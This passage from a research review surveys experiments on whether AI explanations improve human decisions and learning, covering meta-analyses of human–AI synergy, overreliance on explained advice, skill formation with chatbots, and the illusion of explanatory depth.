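Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered far more than whether the AI explained its advice. Synergy was 0.46 when people were better and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
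|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is mistaken. This is only a hypothesis, but it agrees with Chen and colleagues' theoretical result that people can't identify a model's errors from explanations alone. If the hypothesis is right, synergy will become harder to achieve as AI systems become better at tasks than the people they advise.

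Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As in that analysis, people overall did better with AI than without it (0.53), but in the 54 experiments that had also measured the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (−0.35).

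| Meta-analysis | Person with AI against person alone | Explained against unexplained advice | Person with AI against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.07 (not significant) | Not measured |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | No significant difference between experiments | −0.23 |
| Haag | 0.52 | 0.09 | Not measured |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | Larger gains over unaided people in experiments with explanations | −0.35 |

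The last entry in the middle column is the most favourable to explanations, but it comes from comparing different experiments. The experiments with explanations may also have had better AI systems or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, and they did not correct for the number of factors they examined. Haag's figure is better evidence of what explanations do, because researchers assigned people to see the same kind of advice with or without them.

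The agreement in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because some experiments appear in more than one row. Bansal and colleagues' study alone supplied 14 of the 33 comparisons behind Schemmer and colleagues' figure of 0.59.

### Feedback on the outcome

An average over many experiments can hide conditions in which explanations work well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, thought that researchers had rarely given people a chance to learn when the AI is reliable. They checked how the experiments in the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis were designed. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions in which people were told the right answer after each case.

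Experiments that gave explanations but no feedback had clearly negative synergy (*g* = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). Synergy was positive in experiments that gave both (*g* = 0.30), but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). In experiments without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference.

It is reasonable to expect explanations to help more when people also find out whether the advice was right. An engineer who sees that the system's advice is based on low inlet pressure, and then finds nothing wrong with the pump, can start to distrust that reason. After this happens a few times on the hot-water line, the engineer may know where the system's advice is worst. The engineer needs the feedback to discover the error and the explanation to see what misled the system.

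But the evidence is thin. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, against 148 with explanations alone. None of the 74 studies assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked this by adding other features of the experiments to their model one at a time, and the result kept the same direction each time. This makes those features less likely to explain the result, but the check could not cover features that nobody had recorded. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

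Even if feedback produces synergy, people may have learned only when to trust the system, rather than anything about the task. Synergy also doesn't show whether people keep any benefit once they stop using the system.

### Explanations can make bad advice more convincing

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, because they reasoned that a person can add little when the AI is far better. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). Everyone who received advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most. For the logic questions, they were arguments written by experts.

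People and AI together scored higher than either alone in every condition, so such a gain is achievable, but explanations did not significantly increase it. These are the average scores that Schemmer and colleagues later used in their analysis. The last column shows the scores when people saw explanations of the AI's preferred answer.

| Task | Alone | With advice and confidence | With an explanation as well |
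|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 90.5% | 92% |
| Logic questions | 58% | 69.5% | 68.5% |

The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Suppose this happened to the engineers who scored 77%. They now wrongly overrule the system on 5 pumps instead of 9, but they also correct only 2 of its errors instead of 6. Their score is 80 + 2 − 5 = 77, the same as before. Someone looking only at the average would conclude that they had ignored the explanations.

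Bansal and colleagues tried to reduce overreliance, which means following advice when it is wrong. Their AI explained only its preferred answer when it was confident, but explained the alternative as well when it wasn't. This seemed to push people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but it didn't significantly improve their scores. In a pilot study, showing the case for both answers had reduced overreliance. For example, one beer review began with praise and ended badly, and people who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading there.

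If explanations make people accept more advice, the harm should be greatest when the advice is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study of hospital clinicians, published in JAMA in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

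Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their baseline when they used an ordinary model with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they used a model that the researchers had made systematically biased, and explanations did not restore it.

This result is surprising because the explanations revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the medical knowledge to see that this was a poor reason for the diagnosis. A clinician who noticed could have ignored the AI and done no worse than usual. Perhaps they didn't look closely at the highlights, or didn't take a highlighted area to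 be the AI's reason. In either case, knowledge that would expose a bad explanation helps only if people use it.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied what people think when this happens. They asked 200 online participants whether each of twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own, but received no feedback. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The original model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers altered its inputs to make it right only half the time.

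Participants switched from a correct answer to a wrong recommendation about once each on average, but from a wrong answer to a correct recommendation only 0.6 times, so the advice left them slightly worse off. Afterwards they rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and people who did so switched to wrong answers more often. When Matschak and colleagues held trust and responsibility constant in a statistical model, perceived transparency went with fewer wrong switches. They conclude that explanations encourage people both to scrutinise the advice more closely and to let the AI take over.

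That is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the model suggests. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not people's feelings about the AI, so people who had just followed its advice might have rated it as more competent in order to justify their choice. The explanations correlated only weakly (0.105) with wrong switches, equivalent to about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person over twelve cars. With 200 people, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

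Overreliance is a common risk when AI advice comes with an explanation, but explanations don't always make people more likely to follow the advice. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing insulin doses in which people followed the AI more often when it gave explanations. They also describe two experiments, one on predicting reoffending and income and the other on spotting abusive comments, in which people followed the AI about as often with explanations as without them.

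### Experiments in which explanations helped

In one of the clearest successes, an experiment by Buçinca and three co-authors, people decided whether a meal's fat content was above a certain level. According to the figures that Schemmer and colleagues use, people scored 46.5% alone, 68% with advice and 74% with explained advice. The AI alone scored about 75%, so adding explanations brought people's scores almost level with the AI's.

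Without help, these people did no better than chance, so accepting more of the AI's advice was almost bound to improve their decisions. An explanation that merely persuaded them would have raised their scores, and so would an instruction to always follow the AI. But persuasion may not fully explain the improvement, because one kind of explanation, which gave examples, also helped people notice the AI's errors. Participants nonetheless preferred and trusted explanations that stated a rule.

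*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a positive result from medicine, but with a similar limitation: participants saw only correct advice. They could only go wrong by overruling the AI, so anything that made them more willing to agree with it would look like an improvement. The experiment can't show how the same explanations would affect decisions when the AI is wrong.

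Explanations have less room to improve the decisions of people who are already skilled. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in the same order, so practice could have contributed to both increases.

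The accuracy of the advice thus goes a long way towards explaining which experiments succeed. Suppose a system is right in a fraction *a* of cases. An explanation raises the share of its correct recommendations that people accept by *c*, and lowers the share of its errors that they correct by *r*. Their overall accuracy changes by

*a* × *c* − (1 − *a*) × *r*

If *c* and *r* are both 0.1 and the system is right every time, people gain 10 points. At 80% accuracy they gain 6, and at 50%, as in the experiment with cars, they gain nothing. On a set of cases where the system is always wrong, they lose 10. A good explanation would help people correct more errors, making *r* negative, and would then be useful at any level of accuracy.

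### The most an explanation could have added

When an explanation fails to help, it may be a bad explanation, or there may have been nothing for it to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to tell these apart using decision theory. They imagine an ideal reader who knows how every piece of information relates to the right answer, and always takes the action with the best expected result. This reader's average score is

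*R*(*X*) = E[maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *X*]]

where *X* is the information about a case, *s* is the true state of affairs (whether the pump needs to stop), *a* is an action and *u*(*a*, *s*) is how good that action is in that state. Without any information about individual cases, the ideal reader can only pick the action that is best on average, which gives a lower score, *R*(∅). The difference *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) is the most that anyone could gain from reading the cases well.

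For example, suppose 30 of every 100 pumps need to stop, and each correct decision scores 1 point. Someone who knows only this should leave every pump running, which scores 70 points per 100 pumps. If an ideal reader of all the gauges would score 90, the most anyone can gain is 20 points. Suppose engineers with unexplained advice score 80, and an ideal reader who saw only their decisions could do no better. An explanation could then add at most 10 points. If the engineers score 82 with explained advice, the explanation has added 2 of those 10 points.

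The ideal reader in this calculation gains from the gauges, not from the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that once this reader has all the information about a case and the system's prediction, an explanation adds exactly nothing. The system computed the explanation from the same inputs, so it can't contain anything new about the pump. If an explanation helps real engineers, it must be because they had overlooked something in the readings or didn't know what to make of it. (An engineer who can't see all the system's inputs is in a different position, since the explanation may pass some of them on.)

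Guo and colleagues applied their measure to two earlier studies. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they were very bad at on their own, so there was a lot of room to improve. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

But the experiment also had a condition in which the highlighted words were random, and this raised accuracy by 7 points even though random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from showing people something that looked like a reason, which could have made them more willing to follow an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Without this condition, the experiment would have looked like strong evidence that people had used the AI's reasons.

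In the other study, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer and book reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing about the right answer that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. The changes in accuracy were correspondingly small, between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this failure if someone had used it before the study. But they already knew the results, so a correct prediction about a new experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could at least use the method to avoid testing explanations on tasks where even a perfect one would add little.

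The measure covers only the decision at hand. An explanation of cavitation that made no difference to an engineer's decision about today's pump would score zero, even if it taught the engineer something useful for the next pump.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the study with Bansal, proposed a general reason for these disappointing results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's recommendation.

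For example, suppose an AI system's answer is that 8,051 is not a prime number, and its explanation is that 8,051 equals 83 × 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the answer is right. If the explanation were 83 × 96, the same check would expose the mistake. Checking the factors is much easier than finding them. An explanation such as "the last two digits counted most" would not help anyone judge the answer.

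Most of the explanations in these experiments are like the one about the last two digits. A highlighted word in a beer review shows what influenced the AI, but a person still has to read the review to find out whether the reviewer liked the beer. The car buyers' feature scores had the same weakness. Fok and Weld's account also explains why an explanation can expose a bad reason without leading to a good decision. Clinicians who saw that the AI had relied on bone density could have discounted its advice, but would still have had to make the diagnosis themselves.

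Guo and colleagues think that Fok and Weld ask for too much. Information can improve decisions without revealing anything about the case at hand, if it leads people to make better use of what they already know. For instance, a note that the system is often wrong about hot-water pumps doesn't show whether any particular recommendation is right, but it could be very useful to an engineer who knows about cavitation and would otherwise have deferred to the system.

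This seems right, though such a note is useful mainly because the engineer can then check the pump another way, as the engineer did when the gauge on pump 7 failed. A person who had only the screen might well have stopped that pump.

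## Do people learn from explained advice, and what do they keep when it is withdrawn?

To find out whether explained advice teaches people anything lasting, researchers have to measure unaided performance, which is how well people do on new cases once the system is taken away. Such experiments have found gains, losses and no change. The results seem to depend a lot on what people had to do while they had the help.

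### Learning about food from the Meal Assistant

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people two meals and asked which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact about food, such as that avocados are high in fat. Each person answered three questions on each of eight facts. The first was a pre-test, the second came with some form of help, and the third was a post-test without help.

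The help came from a simulated AI system called the Meal Assistant. The researchers told people it was usually right, but it was always right. They tried a different design in each of three experiments. In one, the assistant recommended a meal and gave a reason. In another, people answered first, then saw the recommendation and reason and could change their answer. In the last, the assistant gave only the reason (for example, that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates), and people had to work out which meal it favoured.

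The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

*c* = (later score − pre-test score) / (1 − pre-test score)

Someone who got half of the pre-test questions right and three quarters of the later ones would have a *c* of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. If the score fell, the researchers divided the change by the pre-test score instead. The same people also answered some questions without the assistant and found out afterwards only whether they were right. The table shows their improvement on those questions in brackets.

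| What the assistant provided | People | Improvement with help | Improvement on the post-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| The same, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three designs helped people choose while the assistant was there, with effect sizes (*r*) of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.31, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. But people learned more than they did without the assistant only when it gave an explanation and no recommendation (*r* = 0.23).

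Gajos and Mamykina never compared the designs within one experiment, so differences between the groups of participants could have affected the results. For instance, most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers. But they repeated the third experiment with 300 more people, all volunteers, and got the same result.

The explanations were facts about food, not about how the assistant worked, so people could have used them without it. The test was also easy to pass by rote, since anyone who remembered that avocados are fatty could answer the third question without knowing anything else about nutrition. They didn't have to remember it for long, because the session typically took about six minutes. Yet people who saw a recommendation with the explanation didn't learn even this much.

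### The cognitive-engagement account

Gajos and Mamykina attribute their results to cognitive engagement, the effort people put into processing what they read. Someone who sees a recommendation can just accept it, but someone who sees only that milk is high in carbohydrates has to look for the meal with milk in it, and so thinks about the fact. The idea came partly from an earlier study of navigation aids. Dey and colleagues gave some people a map showing their location and others the same map with arrows for each turn. Both groups found their way equally well, but those without arrows learned more about the area.

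People who enjoy thinking hard gained more from a bare explanation, as the account predicts. They improved by 0.39 on the post-test, compared with 0.26 for people who enjoy it less.

One of the researchers' own comparisons fits less well with the idea that people learn by working out the answer from an explanation. In all three experiments, people also answered some questions without the assistant, then found out whether they were right and read the same kind of explanation. They improved by 0.32 to 0.35 on the post-test, about as much as with the explanation-only assistant. The procedure was almost the same in the second experiment when people answered first and then read a recommendation and an explanation, but they learned nothing. People didn't have to work out the answer from the explanation in either case.

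Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have paid less attention to the explanation because it came from an AI system, or because it looked like optional advice. It may also matter that people who are told "Not quite" can be sure their answer was wrong, which they can't be when a fallible assistant makes a recommendation. So having people reach the answer themselves is probably only one of several ways to get them to think about a reason.

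The researchers also inferred how engaged people were from how much they learned, so their test of the account was circular. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured effort separately from learning. In the study, 124 adults worked on puzzles in which five clues fixed the order of six objects, first alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. For a small charge, the AI revealed the position of one object without explaining why it belonged there. People who spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once the analysis accounted for effort and initial ability.

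This supports the engagement account, but people chose how long to try, and only 49 of the 124 asked for any help. However, the researchers assigned the charge for help at random. People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. The account predicts this order, but the evidence for a real difference is weak (*p* < 0.10 on a one-sided test). At the end, the group with cheap help was as accurate as the others but slower, taking about 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 for the group without AI.

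### When the same pattern keeps coming back

*Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), an experiment from Eindhoven University of Technology, found that people can learn from explained recommendations. The 458 participants each made 80 predictions of the next symbol in a fixed sequence that contained some random noise, and they lost any AI support after the first 40. People given explained advice learned faster than those given unexplained advice or none, and their performance recovered better once the advice was gone. The benefit was much smaller on harder versions of the task.

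Repetition may account for much of the difference from the Meal Assistant result. The assistant explained each fact about food only once, so anyone who skipped an explanation had no second chance to learn that fact. In the Eindhoven experiment, people could see up to 40 explanations of the same pattern. The reason for predicting a symbol was presumably also a fact about the sequence, so understanding the model was nearly the same as understanding the domain. The final 40 predictions were about the same sequence too, so this test is closer to judging more cold-water pumps than to judging the hot-water line.

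The Eindhoven experiment also had a group that received advice without explanations, which Gajos and Mamykina's experiments lacked, so it gives better evidence of what the explanations added.

Other experiments with pictures had mixed results. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), 1,200 people identified biological species. They were more accurate with AI assistance, but adding an explanation to the AI's prediction had no significant further benefit, and people did no better after the assistance than before it. Identifying species is difficult, and the Eindhoven explanations also helped less when the task was hard. But in *Tell me more, tell me more* (2024), 573 people matched street photographs to cities, and they learned more from an AI system's feedback when it included explanations. As with the questions about food, people seem to learn more from an explanation when it is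 part of feedback than when it is part of a recommendation.

When people keep something, it may be knowledge of the AI system. In *CoAX* (2026), people learned to predict the output of a model trained on data about incomes. Some practised with explanations that showed which features mattered. When the explanations were removed, this group still predicted the output better than people who had never seen any. This is the same kind of knowledge as the pump employee's ability to predict the alarm.

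### Explaining where a person is likely to go wrong

Gajos later worked with Buçinca and colleagues to test their proposal for contrastive explanations. Their system still makes a recommendation, but explains it by contrasting it with the answer a person would probably have given.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One such person, Natalie, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates for her, whereas many people would suggest resistance training.

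The system gives each exercise a score,

score = **w** · **g**(*person*, *exercise*)

where **g** is a list of numbers showing how well the exercise suits the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and **w** is a list of weights showing how much each of these matters. The researchers calculated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's choices and another from the choices of ordinary people. To predict a human answer, the system finds the exercise with the highest score under the ordinary people's weights, leaving out the one that the AI recommends. It then uses the expert's weights to compare the two exercises item by item. With invented numbers, the comparison for Natalie might look like this.

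| Contribution to the score | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her fitness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Improves flexibility | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| Suits her preferences | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 1.8 | +0.3 |

The language model GPT-4 turns the items that differ into a prose explanation: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, which Natalie also wants. A one-sided explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including that people can do it indoors, although this is no reason to prefer it to resistance training.

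The 628 participants made five choices alone, 14 with help and then five more alone. The researchers assigned them at random to five groups. The table shows how many of the last five choices participants got right, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

| Help on the 14 choices in the middle | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Recommendation with a one-sided explanation | 39% |
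| Contrast with an exercise picked at random | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, after they gave it | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted human answer | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with a predicted answer scored 8 percentage points higher on a five-question test than those who saw one-sided explanations, a gain of less than half a question (0.35 standard deviations, 95% interval 0.11 to 0.60). While they had help, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (56% and 58%).

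Whether predicting people's mistakes made the difference is less clear. Contrasts with a random exercise did almost as well, and the gap between 47% and 41% could be chance (*p* = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was often a fairly sensible choice. People shown a contrast with their actual answer did not do significantly better than those given one-sided explanations, although this contrast ought to work best because the system doesn't have to guess their answer.

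The comparison with the group that had no AI is also less reliable than it looks, because the researchers describe excluding people only from the groups with AI. They removed anyone who got less than 20% right with AI help or who picked the same exercise more than half the time, which would raise those groups' averages. This wouldn't obviously favour one kind of explanation over another, so the 8-point difference is more trustworthy than the 15-point one.

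These people learned even though they saw a recommendation each time, whereas users of the Meal Assistant did not learn when they saw recommendations. The contrastive form can't be the whole reason, because Gajos and Mamykina's explanations were contrastive too. With only two meals, a reason to choose one is a reason against the other. The exercise task may have been easier to learn from because a few principles, such as which exercises improve flexibility, recurred over 14 cases. People then had to apply those principles to new characters, which tests understanding slightly better than remembering a fact about avocados does.

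What they learned did not protect them from bad advice. The AI was right in about 71% of cases. When it was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw one-sided explanations or contrasts with a predicted answer. The researchers made these errors tempting by having the AI recommend the wrong exercise people were most likely to choose anyway. The last five choices came in the same session as the rest, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have done better a month later.

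### Programmers and students with a chatbot

The systems in these experiments gave everyone in a group the same kind of help, whereas users of a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT decide whether to ask for an answer, an explanation or both.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The researchers gave the programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks and told them to work as fast as they could. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

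The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010). (The paper describes this as 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) They weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The difference in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI, so the people without AI had more practice finding errors.

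Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
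| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own methods, so people who wanted to understand Trio, or found it easier, may have asked more about it. Weighted by group size, the AI users' scores averaged about 51%, which implies an average of about 66% for the programmers without AI. The 12 who used the AI to understand the library averaged about 69%. They apparently avoided the loss seen among AI users overall, but there is little sign that the explanations taught them more than working without AI would have.

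Asking for an occasional explanation was clearly not enough. Of the 25 AI users with a recording, 21 asked for at least one. Those who typed out the AI's code took longer than those who pasted it, but scored about the same on the quiz. Shen and Tamkin conclude that mental effort may matter more than time spent, which is close to Gajos and Mamykina's view.

A larger experiment with students had the opposite result. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Only some could use AI. All of them then took a five-question multiple-choice test without help, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, again without help.

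Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. This is a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, or about a third of a question. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. More students with AI access broke the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain.

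Of the students who were free to use AI, 68% did so. If access made no difference to the rest, the average gain among users was about 10 points (6.7 / 0.68). Gains tended to be larger among students with better grades and admission test scores.

The overall quality of students' essays changed little while they had AI. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, the students who had used AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. They had most often asked the AI to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes classed 49% of the AI users as "augmentation" users, who used the AI much like a tutor, and 32% as "automation" users, who had it do the work. The augmentation users kept their test gains for a week. AI improved the automation users' first essays, but that improvement disappeared when they wrote without it. Like the programmers, the students chose how to use AI, so the difference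 may partly reflect existing differences between the students.

### Why some people gained and others lost

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that people in controlled experiments repeatedly perform better with AI, but their ability afterwards is unchanged or lower, and that the outcome varies a lot with how the interaction is designed. The programmers and the students had different outcomes even though both groups used GPT-4o, so the quality of the AI is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

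A better explanation is that the AI replaced different kinds of work. The programmers needed practice at writing and fixing code, and the AI took over both. The students mainly needed to learn facts and ideas, and the AI took over some of the drafting. They spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information, which mattered more for the test. By this reasoning, an engineer could safely let a monitoring system write the maintenance report, but would learn less about pumps if it also diagnosed the fault.

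People's aims differed too. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and asked them to work quickly, which gave them a good reason to let an assistant write the code. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn about a topic and said that their performance would affect their earnings. An operator with a minute to decide about a pump is more like the programmers. Showing that operator only the reasons, without the recommendation, might teach them more but could also slow the decision. This approach worked well for meals partly because there were only two to choose from, so the reason was nearly enough to identify the answer. With seven possible faults, "the inlet pressure is low" would leave the operator much more to work out. Gajos and Mamykina's results also don't show what would happen if some of the reasons were wrong.

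Whether help appears to teach people anything also depends on what the comparison group did. Explanations from the Meal Assistant did better than a bare "Correct" or "Not quite", but no better than feedback with the same explanations and no AI. The programmers without AI had to read the instructions and fix their own mistakes, and an assistant could explain Trio well but still teach less than that demanding work did. Assistants can now complete much longer programming tasks than these with little human involvement, and Shen and Tamkin expected such tools to leave people knowing even less about the code.

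The tests also measured different things. Remembering a fact for a few minutes, continuing a sequence and choosing an exercise for a new person are all close to what people had just practised. The students' test a week later is much better evidence that learning lasts, though it covered the same topic. Shen and Tamkin's questions about faulty code may be the best test of insight, because a person who has only seen working programs has to see why this one fails. People with AI also fell furthest behind those without it on these questions. None of the experiments tested transfer to a problem as different from the practised one as the ship's propeller is from a pump.

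## Can an explanation make people feel they understand when they do not?

Most people who use an AI system never take a test without it, so they have to judge for themselves what they have learned. Many researchers also rely on people's own judgment when they measure perceived understanding, which is how well people say they understand. Well before anyone used such ratings to judge AI explanations, psychologists had found that people tend to overrate their understanding.

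### The illusion of explanatory depth

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how the item works, including how each step causes the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

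People rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts.

People may overrate their understanding because they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English uses the same words for both. Someone connecting a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. The pump employee, who handles every alarm correctly, could easily make this mistake and sincerely claim to understand why pumps have to stop.

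It is less clear what the fall in ratings measures. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three experiments in which explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings for unrelated things. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. Trying to explain a zip may show people a gap in what they know about zips, but it can't have shown them what they didn't know about snow. They may have become less confident in general, or started to use a stricter standard for "understand". A fall in ratings is therefore a sign that people were too confident, but it doesn't measure how much they knew.

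### Is the feeling of understanding evidence of anything?

The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) criticises the feeling of understanding more broadly in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*. He argues that people accept an explanation when it "feels right", although the feeling is no evidence that the explanation is true. The ancient physician Galen presumably had this feeling when he wrongly attributed melancholy to black bile. People can also learn a lot without the feeling. In speech experiments, people who had listened to certain speakers for several days recognised words faster and more accurately when those speakers said them, but they hadn't noticed that they were learning anything about voices.

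Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Some months later, 84% of them remembered having found the results more predictable than they actually had. An explanation from an AI system could have the same effect, since it usually arrives with the answer. An engineer who reads that pump 4 should stop because the inlet pressure is low may think, wrongly, that they would have worked this out themselves.

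The other source is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people answered questions about the most common causes of death in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1 (about 99% sure), and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds of at least 10,000 to 1. Trout thinks overconfidence is especially damaging in science, because people who feel they understand something stop looking for a better explanation.

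These results don't show that the feeling of understanding is useless. Trout denies that it is even positively correlated with an explanation's accuracy, but in the study he cites, people were right more often when they were surer. Their confidence was somewhat informative, though much less than they thought. The study asked questions of fact, however, and people may judge their grasp of an explanation less well. Trout also concedes that the feeling has sometimes accompanied very secure theories, including Darwin's. He mentions a study in which rigorous feedback eliminated overconfidence, but adds that scientists never get feedback like that. An engineer who finds out after every decision whether the pump was really failing might get something closer to it, and could then learn how far to trust the feeling.

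De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, also rejected Trout's conclusion and defended a pragmatic kind of understanding that matters to knowledge. De Regt holds that understanding a theory means being able to use it. If so, other people can check whether a scientist understands a theory, regardless of whether the scientist feels that they do.

Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is a valid sign of actual understanding only when the explanation is accurate. If this is right, users of AI systems can seldom know whether to trust the feeling, because they can seldom tell whether an explanation is accurate.

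### What people think they know about a model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion of explanatory depth among non-technical users of explainable AI. Their explanations split a single prediction into the contributions of each input, like the pump system's scores of 0.6 for inlet pressure and 0.3 for vibration. Users have to work out how the system behaves in general from many such cases. As with the zips, people rated their own understanding lower when the researchers examined that understanding.

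Because each explanation is clear, someone who has read ten may feel that they know the system. But the scores for pump 4 don't show whether low pressure would still have counted most if the vibration had been normal, and a person may notice this only when someone asks.

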